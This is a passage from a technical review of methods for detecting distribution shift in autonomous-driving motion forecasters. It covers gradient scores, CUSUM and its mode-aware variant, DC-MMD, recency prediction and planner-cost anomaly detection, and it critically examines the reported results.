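The first forecast has a lower loss than the second, but its gradient with respect to the mean is more than twelve times as large. A narrow spread lowers the first term of the loss, but that term doesn't depend on the mean, so it doesn't contribute to this gradient. This example illustrates the mechanism but is not a proof from De Vita and colleagues, who argue more generally that the gradient measures how much the hidden representation would have to change to fit the input. Their score also includes the gradients for the spreads and path weights, passed back through the last layer.

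The parked car in the third row behaves just as the decoder predicted, but its gradient is the largest of the three. If a decoder's spreads are correct, the typical gradient is about $1.4/\sigma$, which is large wherever the forecast is narrow. This is a drawback, because a confident forecast can raise the score whether it is wrong or right.

### Gradient scores for images

Gradient scores come from image classification, where researchers disagreed from the start about whether large or small gradients indicate novelty. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020) computes the loss against a "confounding label" that marks every class as correct, and treats large gradients as a sign of an unfamiliar image. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) uses the same kind of label and finds that gradients separate familiar from unfamiliar images better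 than activations or the loss do. But the familiar dataset in that comparison was also the simplest, so complexity may account for part of the difference.

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, found the opposite direction. Their score, GradNorm, measures the gradient of the loss against a uniform target, in which every class has the same probability. For the last layer, it reduces to

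$$S_{\text{GradNorm}} = \lVert h \rVert_1 \sum_{k=1}^{C} \left| \tfrac{1}{C} - p_k \right|,$$

where $h$ is the feature vector entering that layer and $p_k$ the predicted probability of class $k$ out of $C$. A confident prediction is far from uniform, so familiar images get larger gradients. With four classes, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 make the sum 1.44, while 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 make it 0.3. When Huang and colleagues used the predicted class as the target instead, familiar images had the smaller gradients and the two groups overlapped heavily. De Vita and colleagues cite this work as evidence that shifted inputs tend to produce larger gradients, which is the reverse of its main result.

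GradNorm reached an average AUROC of 86.3 per cent on a large image benchmark, compared with 82.7 for the best earlier score, but it probably does not need gradients. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, point out that its formula contains only feature size and output confidence, both of which a network computes anyway. On small benchmarks, the confidence term alone reached 93.5 per cent, compared with 90.6 for GradNorm. On the large benchmark, feature size multiplied by another measure of confidence reached 87.9 per cent, compared with 86.4 for GradNorm.

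The score for forecasting the past can be simplified in a similar way. If the last layer is linear, the score depends on the scene only through the decoder's forecast and the observed late half. A developer could compute $e/\sigma^2$ directly and check whether it detects shift as well as the full gradient does. De Vita and colleagues don't report this comparison.

A closer forerunner of their method addresses a regression task, estimating depth from a single camera image. Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025), in *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, run a trained network on an image and its mirror image, flip the second result back, and use the squared difference between the two results as the loss. They use the gradients of this loss at the decoder's feature maps to estimate each pixel's uncertainty. In one test on driving images, they removed pixels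 in order of uncertainty and measured how much the remaining error exceeded the error under a perfect ordering. This excess was 0.53 with gradients and 2.87 with a baseline similar to the loss alone. The result supports using gradients to find errors, but it doesn't test whether they detect distribution shift.

### Results on Shifts

On Shifts, forecasting the past reached an AUROC of 71.0 per cent, compared with 56.8 for the latent mixture on the same encoder. De Vita and colleagues also varied the task and where they took the gradient. Their masked autoencoder hides a random half of the positions and fills them in. This is often easier than forecasting the late half, which requires extrapolation, because most hidden positions have visible ones on both sides.

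| Task | Loss alone | Gradient, all weights | Gradient, latent vector | Gradient, last layer's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole track | 50.0% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 50.6% |
| Fill in hidden positions | 49.0% | 57.5% | 56.1% | 50.5% |
| Forecast the late half | 51.0% | 58.7% | 60.2% | 71.3% |

Only one combination stands out. De Vita and colleagues conclude that forecasting is the better task, but their comparison changes the loss as well as the task. Both autoencoders minimise the squared error and predict no spread. The gradient of a squared error with respect to the output is twice the error, so at the last layer it should rank scenes much as the loss does. The AUROCs of 50.6 and 50.0 per cent for copying fit this. Testing an autoencoder that predicts a spread would show whether the gain comes from forecasting or from dividing the error by the spread.

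Predicted spread alone is probably not the explanation, since the original forecaster's spread had an AUROC of only 50.3 per cent on Shifts. The loss had an AUROC of 51 per cent, so late halves in the new cities are about as likely under the decoder's forecasts as those in Moscow. The gradient must therefore respond to some other difference between the cities.

Tracking noise might explain the higher scores in Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv. For a parked car with a predicted spread of 5 centimetres, a 5-centimetre error in its tracked position gives a gradient of 20, while a one-metre error with a spread of one metre gives a gradient of 1. If tracks in those cities are slightly noisier, the score would rise even if people drive the same way. Researchers could test this by adding a few centimetres of noise to Moscow tracks, or by scoring parked and moving vehicles separately. De Vita and colleagues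 don't report whether high scores coincide with large errors in the actual forecast, so it is unclear whether a planner could use the score to decide which forecasts to distrust.

### Argoverse and the direction of the score

On the Argoverse splits that leave out turns or fast tracks, the detector based on forecasting the past did better than the three detectors that use HiVT's latent features.

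| Missing group | Kernel density | One-class support vector machine | Isolation forest | Forecasting the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 56.1% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| Fast tracks | 70.8% | 61.6% | 65.4% | 79.2% |

The method leads by 8 to 15 AUROC points. The shifted scenes often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, so these AUROCs depend on whether a larger or a smaller gradient counts as a sign of shift. De Vita and colleagues don't explain how they chose between the two. They note that results varied more between runs here than on Shifts.

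The formula for a single Gaussian suggests that training on familiar scenes doesn't determine whether the gradient grows or shrinks in a new kind of scene. If the error doubles and the predicted spread stays the same, the gradient doubles. If the error doubles and the spread triples, the gradient falls to two ninths of its former value.

A detector can avoid the choice by flagging scores that are either unusually high or unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) do this for likelihoods in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They test whether a likelihood is typical of the training distribution, because a generative model can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar data than to its own training data.

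Ignoring the direction has a cost. Suppose the scores of familiar and shifted scenes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation and different means. If a one-sided score has an AUROC of $p$, a score based on the distance from the familiar mean has an AUROC of

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If the scores were normally distributed and the detector didn't know in which direction they would shift, an AUROC of 71 per cent would fall to 59 per cent. The 79.2 per cent for fast tracks would fall to 67 per cent, below the kernel density's 70.8 per cent. The real scores may not be normally distributed, but much of the lead on Argoverse may depend on knowing the direction.

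Developers can also choose a detector's settings using artificial shifts instead of real shifted scenes. Javid and colleagues measure how strongly a denoiser's internal features respond to small changes in an image. They pick the layer where this response best separates ordinary images from rotated and flipped copies, and treat images with a stronger response as less familiar. Developers of a driving system could similarly use bent roads or altered tracks to decide, before deployment, whether a high or low score indicates a shift, though a real shift might still move the score the other way.

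This problem doesn't undermine the main result on Shifts, where the shifted scenes had larger gradients, as De Vita and colleagues expected.

### Collisions in a simulator

De Vita and colleagues also tested the score as an early warning of crashes. They trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning for each of three tasks in a highway simulator, and collected 10,000 episodes without a collision to train the detector. They then measured how well the score separated safe episodes from crashes one second before impact.

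| Detector | Merging | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 99.9% | 64.3% | 85.1% |
| Masked autoencoder | 99.9% | 65.5% | 85.8% |
| Isolation forest | 99.1% | 67.9% | 91.1% |
| Forecasting the past | 99.9% | 96.1% | 95.8% |

Merging is too easy to distinguish the detectors, but the lead at the intersection is large. One second is still a short warning, because a car at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, which is all the distance it has left.

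Whether these crashes count as distribution shift is debatable. The same policy drove in the same simulator in both groups of episodes, and some crashes are normal for that policy. They are absent from the training data only because De Vita and colleagues selected episodes by outcome. The test therefore measures how well the score predicts failure, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the score would respond to a new town or different driving habits.

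A simpler monitor might also do well here. Two cars a second from impact are usually close together and approaching each other, so the time until they would collide at their current speeds is an obvious baseline, but the comparison doesn't include it.

### Running cost and replication

In the simulator, the detector took about 3 milliseconds per step with a small decoder and about 4 with a larger one, while the driving policy took about 1. These times are for small networks built for that simulator. With HiVT, the detector would need to run the encoder a second time, because the stretched early half is a different input from the full track. The latent mixture avoids this second run by reusing the vector the forecaster has already computed.

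De Vita and colleagues published their results and code in April 2026, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by December. Results with other encoders would be especially informative. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) benchmarked detectors on image classifiers in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* and found that the best kind of detector depends on how the trained network arranges its features. Gradient scores did better where images of the same class formed looser clusters. A forecaster has no classes, so its developer can't apply that finding directly and would have to test the score on each new encoder.

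## Detectors that watch the stream of past forecast errors

A vehicle can check every forecast a few seconds after making it, once it has seen where the other car went, so it collects a stream of forecast errors as it drives. When forecasts get worse, the distribution of these errors changes, and a detector can look for this change without any information about the road or the forecaster. Such a detector can also find pure conditional shift, where familiar scenes lead to new futures, because the errors depend on those futures. But it can't raise a justified alarm until some forecasts have already failed.

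### Deriving CUSUM

Let $f$ be the density of errors in familiar traffic and $g$ their density after a shift. An error $e$ is evidence of the shift by the amount $\ln\,[g(e)/f(e)]$, which is positive if the error is more likely under $g$. If the errors are independent, the evidence that the shift began at step $\nu$ is the sum of these amounts from $\nu$ to the present. Nobody knows $\nu$, so the detector uses the starting point with the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative:

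$$W_t = \max\Bigl(0,\ \max_{1 \le \nu \le t}\ \sum_{i=\nu}^{t} \ln\frac{g(e_i)}{f(e_i)}\Bigr).$$

The detector doesn't have to try every starting point again at each step. A new error adds the same amount to all the earlier sums, so the best starting point remains the best until its sum falls below zero, when the count starts afresh. This gives

$$W_t = \max\Bigl(0,\ W_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\Bigr), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

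This is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$.

Suppose familiar errors are normally distributed around 1 metre and shifted errors around 2 metres, both with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The evidence from an error of $e$ metres is then $\tfrac12[(e-1)^2 - (e-2)^2] = e - 1.5$.

| Step | Error | Evidence | Sum $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
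| 2 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

With a threshold of 2, the alarm sounds at the fifth error. None of these errors would justify an alarm on its own, since about one familiar error in 18 exceeds 2.6 metres. The floor at zero keeps a long drive in familiar conditions from delaying a later alarm. Each familiar error lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, so without the floor a hundred of them would take it to about −50, and it would take about a hundred shifted errors to bring it back to zero.

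A CUSUM threshold of 2 is too low for driving because it guarantees only about seven steps between false alarms on average, compared with about 1,100 at a threshold of 7. If the errors are independent and their densities before and after the shift are known, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for its false-alarm rate.

The same sum can detect a change in driving habits. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of drivers turn at a certain kind of junction in the training city and 60 per cent in the new one. Each car that turns adds $\ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69$ to the sum, and each car that goes straight adds $\ln(0.4/0.7) = -0.56$. In the new city these terms average 0.19 per car, so the sum would take about 36 cars to reach a threshold of 7.

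### Knowing less about the shift

Guo and colleagues applied CUSUM to GRIP++ and FQA, two forecasters that each predict a single path. They used city traffic from ApolloScape and nuScenes and motorway traffic from NGSIM, and created the shift by slightly altering observed tracks. The forecast errors roughly followed a mixture of two Gaussians both before and after the shift.

A developer can measure forecast errors on familiar data, but usually doesn't know what the errors will look like after a shift. Guo and colleagues tested versions of CUSUM that assume different amounts of knowledge about the post-shift errors. The detection delays are for GRIP++ on ApolloScape, with forecast error measured by ADE and every threshold set to give the same mean time to false alarm (MTFA).

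| Detector | Familiar errors | Shifted errors | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, full knowledge | Mixture | Mixture | 3 |
| CUSUM, partial knowledge | Mixture | One Gaussian | 5 |
| CUSUM, less knowledge | One Gaussian | One Gaussian | 8 |
| Distance from a moving average | – | – | 15 |
| Chi-square test | – | – | 50 |

Even the single Gaussian for shifted errors has the correct mean and variance, so all three versions of CUSUM use information about the shift they are meant to discover. With a wrong density $\hat g$ in place of $g$, the average evidence from a shifted error is

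$$D(g \,\|\, f) - D(g \,\|\, \hat g),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The detector works only if this is positive, meaning that the assumed density is closer to the real shifted errors than the familiar density is. It was positive in all their tests.

For a developer who knows nothing about the shifted errors, Guo and colleagues propose moving the familiar density toward larger errors by a chosen distance $\kappa$, so that $\hat g(e) = f(e - \kappa)$. As false alarms become rare, the detector's worst-case delay over all shifts that raise the errors by at least $\kappa$ approaches the lowest that any detector can achieve.

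If $\kappa$, the shift size the detector is set to look for, is too large, the detector can miss a smaller real shift. In their test with a real shift of 2.5, the detector worked with $\kappa = 1$ and failed with $\kappa = 5$ and $\kappa = 10$. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one and a real shift of $\eta$, each shifted error adds $\kappa(\eta - \kappa/2)$ on average to the evidence for a shift. In this test, that average is 2 for $\kappa = 1$, zero for $\kappa = 5$ and −25 for $\kappa = 10$. When $\kappa$ is more than twice $\eta$, the average is negative, so the shifted errors count as evidence that nothing has changed.

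A real shift may also leave most forecasts as accurate as before. Suppose that in a new city nine errors in ten stay around 1 metre and the tenth is 5 metres, which is more than a lane's width. With $\kappa = 1$, the average evidence is $0.9 \times (-0.5) + 0.1 \times 3.5 = -0.1$. Because this average is negative, the sum keeps returning to zero despite the large errors.

The reported delays are hard to reconcile with one another. Guo and colleagues list an average evidence of 1.98 per shifted error for GRIP++ with full knowledge, so the detector should take about four steps to reach a threshold of 7. It took 14 steps in their illustrated run, and 17 for the same run in the workshop version of the paper. The workshop version also plots delay against the logarithm of the MTFA. Where that logarithm is 3, the detector with partial knowledge takes 25 steps and the one with less knowledge takes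 30, compared with the reported delays of 5 and 8. Delay should grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm, so if the logarithm is to base ten, the shorter delays would belong to detectors that raise a false alarm every four to six steps.

### Waiting for the future

The published delays leave out the wait for each forecast's horizon to pass, which is 6 steps on ApolloScape, 12 on nuScenes and 25 on NGSIM. ApolloScape has two steps per second, so a published delay of 3 steps is 1.5 seconds. Waiting for the last forecast's horizon to pass adds 3 seconds, so the alarm comes about 4.5 seconds after the change. A car at 15 metres per second travels nearly 70 metres in that time.

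The wait can be somewhat shorter when the traffic itself changes. Forecasts made just before the change also go wrong, because they cover time after it. The errors therefore start to rise immediately and reach their full size after one forecast horizon. Altered tracks don't produce this early rise, because the alteration affects only the forecaster's input.

A developer could also monitor errors over a shorter horizon, which can be measured sooner. These errors are harder to distinguish from noise. If a forecaster misjudges a car's speed by one metre per second, the error is half a metre after half a second and three metres after three seconds. With half a metre of tracking noise, the error is barely noticeable at first but obvious by three seconds. Running a separate sum for each horizon would detect large failures quickly and smaller ones later, but it would also raise more false alarms.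 Guo and colleagues monitor only errors over the full horizon.

GRIP++ and FQA each return one path, so their ADE is well defined. For a forecaster that returns several weighted paths, the negative log-likelihood would be a better error to monitor than the minADE, which ignores the weights.

### One surprise counted several times

CUSUM adds each error as if it were independent of the last. But forecasts made one step apart cover mostly the same future positions, sharing five of six on ApolloScape, 11 of 12 on nuScenes and 24 of 25 on NGSIM. One driver's unexpected braking can therefore raise several errors in a row. If it raises six of them to 3 metres in the worked example, the sum grows by 9, so this one event is enough to pass a threshold of 7.

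The theoretical false-alarm rate doesn't hold when the forecasts' futures overlap. A developer could avoid the overlap by using only every sixth error, but this would make detection slower. Alternatively, the developer could choose the threshold by replaying long familiar drives, with the errors in their original order.

The published experiments may avoid the problem by accident. Guo and colleagues drew 2,500 scenes at random from each dataset and followed one target vehicle per scene. If they joined these scenes into a stream, neighbouring errors came from unrelated situations and were probably much less correlated than on a real drive.

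Designers also have to choose which cars' forecast errors to monitor. A single car may leave the vehicle's view within seconds, before enough errors have accumulated. Combining the forecast errors for all nearby cars gives a longer stream, but one surprise, such as a failed traffic light, would then affect many of the errors at once.

### Low-error and high-error modes

Errors can stay high for a while even in familiar traffic, for example while the vehicle crosses a busy junction. In the worked example, ten consecutive ordinary errors of 2 metres would add 5 to the sum. *Dynamic Aware* (Guo and Su, 2025) addresses this by splitting familiar errors into a low-error mode and a high-error mode, each with its own density and threshold.

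The share of errors in each mode depends on both the forecaster and the traffic. On ApolloScape, the low-error mode accounts for 44 per cent of GRIP++'s errors and 79 per cent of FQA's. On NGSIM, more than half of each forecaster's errors belong to the high-error mode, although Guo and Su describe motorway traffic as mostly low-error with occasional high-error spells. They found no reliable sign of a mode change in the number of road users, their speeds or the map, so the detector has to infer the mode from the errors.

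Their method, Mode-Aware CUSUM, repeats the following steps for each error $e_t$.

1. Choose the mode $m$ with the larger $\pi_m f_m(e_t)$, where $\pi_m$ is the mode's share of familiar errors and $f_m$ its density.
2. Estimate the standard deviation $\hat\sigma_m$ of errors in that mode over a window of 50, and set $d_m = r_m \hat\sigma_m$. The constant $r_m$ is 0.5 for the low-error mode and 0.3 for the high-error mode.
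3. Compute a threshold from the target rates of false alarms, $\alpha$, and missed shifts, $\beta$:
$$h_m = \frac{2}{d_m^2}\,\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}.$$
4. Move the mode's current threshold a tenth of the way towards $h_m$.
5. Add $\ln\,[g(e_t)/f_m(e_t)]$ to that mode's sum, with a floor at zero, and raise an alarm if the sum reaches the threshold.

After an alarm, both sums reset to zero. When the shifted density $g$ is unknown, the method replaces it with either a single Gaussian or the mode's own density moved up by $\kappa$, as in the first paper.

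The logarithm in the threshold formula is a limit on evidence from Wald's sequential test. Dividing it by $d_m^2/2$, the evidence expected per step, gives a number of steps, but the algorithm compares the result with a sum of evidence. The threshold also depends on the unit of length. With both target rates at 5 per cent and a standard deviation of one metre in the low-error mode, the threshold is 24. If the developer records the same errors in feet, it is 2.2, although the evidence is unchanged. Noisier errors also lower the threshold, when one would expect them to raise it. The defaults may work on the data for which Guo and Su chose them, but they may not work on other data.

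Step 1 can also hide part of a shift, because it usually assigns a large error caused by the shift to the high-error mode, where such an error is less unusual. If a new city puts the forecaster in its high-error mode 80 per cent of the time instead of 20, every error may look normal for its mode. The version that moves each mode's density by $\kappa$ would then produce little evidence of a shift, even though the average error has risen a lot.

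The measured gains over ordinary CUSUM are nevertheless clear.

| Method | AUROC, GRIP++ | AUROC, FQA | AUPR, GRIP++ | AUPR, FQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 48% | 53% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Gaussian mixture, one error at a time | 78% | 81% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| CUSUM with one mixture | 87% | 89% | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 93% | 95% | 11.1% | 19.5% |

Even for the best method, the AUPR (precision averaged over all levels of recall) was below 20 per cent, which indicates that shifted errors were rare in the test.

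The delay was 8.2 steps with full knowledge of the shifted errors, 9.1 with partial knowledge and 12.4 with none. The false-alarm rate was about 0.035 in all three cases. Guo and Su define this rate as the reciprocal of the MTFA, so it means one false alarm about every 29 steps, or every 14 seconds at two steps per second. A detector that raised alarms at random at the same rate would have a delay of 29 steps. The method detects shifts much faster than that, but at this setting it raises false alarms too often for any driver or remote operator to tolerate.

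Guo and Su generated synthetic error sequences of 3,000 steps to test whether modes explain the gain. Mode-Aware CUSUM cut the detection delay from 18.7 steps to 11.2 when modes persisted for a while and then switched, but only from 12.3 to 11.8 when the mode never changed, as expected if modes are the reason. Guo and Su cite a companion paper for formal guarantees, but its theorems on delay and false alarms concern a different algorithm.

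### Comparing pairs of errors

That companion paper introduces DC-MMD (data-driven cumulative maximum mean discrepancy). Guo and Su model familiar errors with a hidden Markov model. The forecaster is in an unobserved low-error or high-error state, the next state depends only on the current one, and each state has its own error density. A shift can change these densities or the probabilities of moving between states.

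To detect both, DC-MMD examines pairs of consecutive errors, $x_t = (e_{t-1}, e_t)$. It collects 50 errors, which form 49 pairs, and measures how far these pairs are from a reference set of familiar pairs. The measure uses a kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two pairs. The Gaussian kernel here is

$$k(x, y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - y\rVert^2}{2 \times 0.8^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical pairs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared distance between the block's pairs $X$ and the reference pairs $Y$ is

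$$D^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X, X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y, Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X, Y)],$$

where $X'$ and $Y'$ are further independent draws from the same two sets. If both sets have the same distribution, the average similarity within each equals the similarity between them, and $D$ is zero.

Suppose familiar errors switch between long, equal stretches at 1 metre and at 2 metres, and after a shift they switch at every step. Each value is as common as before, so a detector that looks at errors one at a time misses the shift. But pairs of consecutive errors change from nearly all (1, 1) or (2, 2) to (1, 2) or (2, 1). The average similarity between pairs is 0.60 within each set and 0.46 across the two sets, which gives a distance of 0.54 between the sets.

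DC-MMD adds up these distances across blocks much as CUSUM adds up evidence:

$$W_j = \max\bigl(0,\ W_{j-1} + D_j - \zeta\bigr).$$

The offset $\zeta$ is included because even a familiar block of 49 pairs never matches the reference exactly. The detector raises an alarm when $W_j$ exceeds a threshold $b$. It needs only a reference from familiar traffic, not a density for the shifted errors.

The kernel also limits the effect of extreme errors. In the worked CUSUM example, a single error of 10 metres adds 8.5 to the sum and triggers an alarm at a threshold of 7. In DC-MMD, the same error belongs to two of the 49 pairs and can change the block's distance by at most $2\sqrt{2}/49 \approx 0.06$. This limit should make false alarms from isolated tracking failures rarer, but it also makes the detector slow to react to a rare, very dangerous error.

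### What the DC-MMD guarantee requires

Zhang, Sun and colleagues developed the theory in *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* (2022) and tested it on faults in electrical grids and solar panels. They proved that the MTFA is at least $m e^{qb}$, where $m$ is the block length and $q$ a positive constant, while the worst-case delay grows at most in proportion to $b$. For a given false-alarm rate, this is the best possible rate of growth. Their version compares each block of new data with a block from a second stream known to be familiar. A car has no such stream, so Guo and Su use a fixed reference estimated from training errors.

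Forecast errors tend to be smaller on training scenes than on new scenes of the same kind, so ordinary traffic may look slightly shifted when compared with a reference built from training errors. A developer should instead estimate the reference from scenes of the same kind that were held out of training.

The choice of offset also undermines the guarantee. The theory requires the sum to drift downwards in familiar traffic, so the offset must be larger than the average distance of a familiar block. Guo and Su set it equal to that average, 0.05, which gives no drift. The time until the sum crosses the threshold by chance then grows roughly with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially. The proof by Zhang, Sun and colleagues also assumes that the offset exceeds a bound on sampling noise. With 50 errors per block and one noisy set of pairs, that bound is at least $\sqrt{2/49} \approx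 0.20$, four times the offset. DC-MMD may still work well with these settings, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

### Results and their units

Of the methods tested, DC-MMD has the highest AUROC on all three datasets. On ApolloScape, recorded in dense Beijing traffic, it reaches 84 per cent, while methods that judge one error at a time stay near 60 per cent. Guo and Su also report detection delays 15 to 35 per cent shorter than those of earlier methods. The table gives delays in steps for Gaussian errors and for two distributions in which extreme errors are more common.

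| Method | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-MMD | 17.5 | 20.5 | 20.7 |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 26.9 | 32.0 | 34.4 |
| CUSUM with one mixture | 36.2 | 43.4 | 47.0 |
| CUSUM with one Gaussian | 41.4 | 57.1 | 62.9 |
| Gaussian mixture, one error at a time | 47.6 | 60.0 | 66.1 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 59.4 | 73.1 | 80.8 |

DC-MMD slows down least when extreme errors become common, which fits the limit that the kernel places on each error.

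These delays apply at an "MTFA ≈ 2", which is most likely a base-ten logarithm, making the MTFA 100 steps. The Mode-Aware CUSUM paper uses this logarithm explicitly. The figure can't mean two steps, because a detector that decides only at the end of each 50-step block can't raise an alarm before step 50. If the unit were blocks, the MTFA would also be 100 steps. On ApolloScape, that is a false alarm every 50 seconds on average.

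A separate comparison, for an unknown shift, uses an MTFA of about 1, and it is not useful whether that figure is a logarithm or a number of blocks. If it is a logarithm, the MTFA is ten steps, which is impossible with 50-step blocks. Random alarms every ten steps on average would also have an average delay of only ten steps, compared with 16.4 to 32.6 for the methods tested. If it is one block, DC-MMD raises an alarm at the end of every first block, regardless of the traffic. The result was also nearly a tie, with an average delay of 16.7 steps for DC-MMD and 16.4 for CUSUM with an assumed shift of $\kappa = 2$.

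The delay of 17.5 steps doesn't fit 50-step blocks either. If a change comes at a random point in a block, the detector waits about 25 steps on average for the block to end, and all 50 in the worst case. The general bound Guo and Su prove on the worst-case delay is always above 50 steps. A footnote on computing time mentions updates over a sliding window, which may explain the discrepancy. A detector that recalculates the distance at every step can raise an alarm at any step. But consecutive windows then share 49 of their 50 errors, and the guarantee applies to blocks that don't overlap.

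Results can't be compared across the three papers, because they report different errors even for the same forecaster (GRIP++) on the same dataset (NGSIM).

| Paper | ADE, familiar | ADE, altered | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First CUSUM paper | 4.35 m | 7.89 m | 81% |
| Mode-Aware CUSUM | 7.29 m | 9.24 m | 27% |
| DC-MMD | 0.73 m | 1.82 m | 149% |

CUSUM with a Gaussian mixture for familiar errors takes 3 steps to detect the shift in the first paper, 12 to 19 in the synthetic tests of the second and 36 in the third. These delays are not comparable across papers, because the familiar error differs by a factor of ten and the shift is much stronger in the last experiment than in the second. Within each paper, the newer method does better.

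These comparisons also don't test whether monitoring errors is better than monitoring latent features. Their "Gaussian mixture" baseline is named after the latent mixture of Wiederer and colleagues, but Guo and Su state that every baseline receives the same stream of single error values. A mixture fitted to one number per step has none of the information in a 128-number feature vector. The original latent mixture would also give its score immediately, without waiting to observe the actual trajectory. A fair test would run the error monitor and the latent mixture on the same drive and measure the seconds from the change to each alarm.

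Mode-Aware CUSUM takes about 5 milliseconds per step with one run of the forecaster, compared with 29 for dropout and 39 for an ensemble, so computation time is not an obstacle.

### Gradual change across many trips

Some shifts develop over weeks, as a sensor ages or a city rebuilds its junctions. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha et al., 2022) detects such changes by training a classifier to predict which of two samples is newer. If nothing has changed, the order can't be predicted from the samples, and any classifier will be right about half the time. Accuracy that stays above that level shows that the old and new data differ.

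The detector starts with a score of 1. Each correct guess multiplies it by $2e/(1+e) \approx 1.46$, and each wrong guess by $2/(1+e) \approx 0.54$, where $e$ is here Euler's number. These factors average exactly 1, so without a shift the expected score stays at 1. A non-negative score with this property has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100. CUSUM has no such bound, since it will eventually raise a false alarm.

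In the main experiment, a simulated aircraft taxied along a runway guided by a camera, by day and then into the evening. An older method, which measures how unusual each new image is, needed 161.18 steps on average to raise an alarm and missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. Recency prediction needed 14.45 steps on average and never missed the change. That speed is close to the fastest possible, because the score can't pass 100 with fewer than 13 correct guesses. In 300 trials without a shift, recency prediction raised two false alarms. In a second experiment, a docking robot's visual target deteriorated a little after every run. The alarm came at run 21, and the robot first failed at run 30.

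Each step in these experiments is a whole episode, such as one complete taxi run, and the detector takes one image from it. Luo and colleagues explain that images from a single run are highly correlated, so several strange images may provide no more evidence than one. For a car, an episode might be a trip, and 14 steps might take a week. A fleet of a hundred cars would provide episodes a hundred times as fast. Luo and colleagues say that the method isn't meant to trigger a safety response to a sudden event within an episode.

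When half the classifier's guesses are right, the score falls by about 11 per cent per step. Unlike CUSUM, which has a floor at zero, it can keep falling below 1 during a long deployment. After a hundred quiet trips, it would take about 44 correct guesses in a row, instead of 13, to reach 100. The score also grows in the long run only if the classifier is right more than 62 per cent of the time, so a weak but lasting shift could go unnoticed. Smaller multiplication factors would lower that limit but slow down alarms for large shifts.

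Luo and colleagues object to monitoring performance alone, because conditions can get steadily worse while performance stays normal and then collapses, as when a bolt loosens for months before it falls out. Recency prediction can give a warning during those months, but it also reacts to harmless changes, such as new lane markings that the forecaster handles well. Luo and colleagues did not test it on motion forecasting. If each sample contained only past tracks and the map, recency prediction would miss a change in driving habits that affected only the futures. A developer could avoid this by including the recorded futures from completed trips, since a detector that compares one trip with the next can run after those futures are recorded.

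## Detectors that ask whether the error matters to the vehicle's plan

Farid and colleagues begin with two cases in which a forecaster wrongly predicts that a car in the next lane will go straight. In the first, the car turns into the self-driving vehicle's lane, and in the second, it turns the other way. Only the first is dangerous, but a novelty score computed before the turn is the same in both cases, and the forecast error measured afterwards may be too. The cases differ in the cost of the vehicle's own plan, a number that rises with danger and discomfort and that the planner tries to keep low.

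### Ranking the real cost

The detector of Farid and colleagues runs alongside the planner.

1. Sample $M$ possible futures for each nearby road user from the forecaster.
2. For each sample and each future time step, compute what the vehicle's plan would cost if that future came true.
3. When the time step arrives, compute the cost again from where the road user really is.
4. Sort the $M$ sampled costs from low to high, and raise an alarm if the real cost is at least as high as number $M - n$ in the list.

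With $n = 0$, the detector raises an alarm only if the real cost is at least as high as the highest sampled cost. Suppose five samples give costs of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The detector raises an alarm if the car turns into the lane and the real cost is 2.1, but not if the car turns away and the real cost is 0.1.

The planner already uses the samples and their costs, so the comparison adds less than 0.1 milliseconds. The detector also compares costs at every step, so it can respond before the whole horizon has passed, unlike a monitor of the full ADE.

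### What the error bounds cover

Farid and colleagues call the real cost a $p$-quantile anomaly if it lies in the top share $p$ of the costs that the forecaster's distribution implies. The detector has only $M$ samples from that distribution, so it can misjudge where the top share begins. They prove that

$$\text{FPR} \le \sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{M}{i} p^i (1-p)^{M-i}, \qquad \text{FNR} \le \sum_{i=n+1}^{M} \binom{M}{i} p^i (1-p)^{M-i},$$

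where FPR and FNR are the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed anomaly. A false alarm can happen only if at most $n$ of the samples fall in the top share, and a miss only if at least $n + 1$ do. The number of samples in the top share follows a binomial distribution.

With $M = 20$, $p = 0.1$ and $n = 0$, the bound on false alarms is $0.9^{20}$, or 12 per cent, and the bound on misses is 88 per cent. Raising $n$ to 4 changes these bounds to 96 and 4 per cent. The sums that define the two bounds together cover every count from 0 to $M$, so they add up to one, and no setting makes both small.

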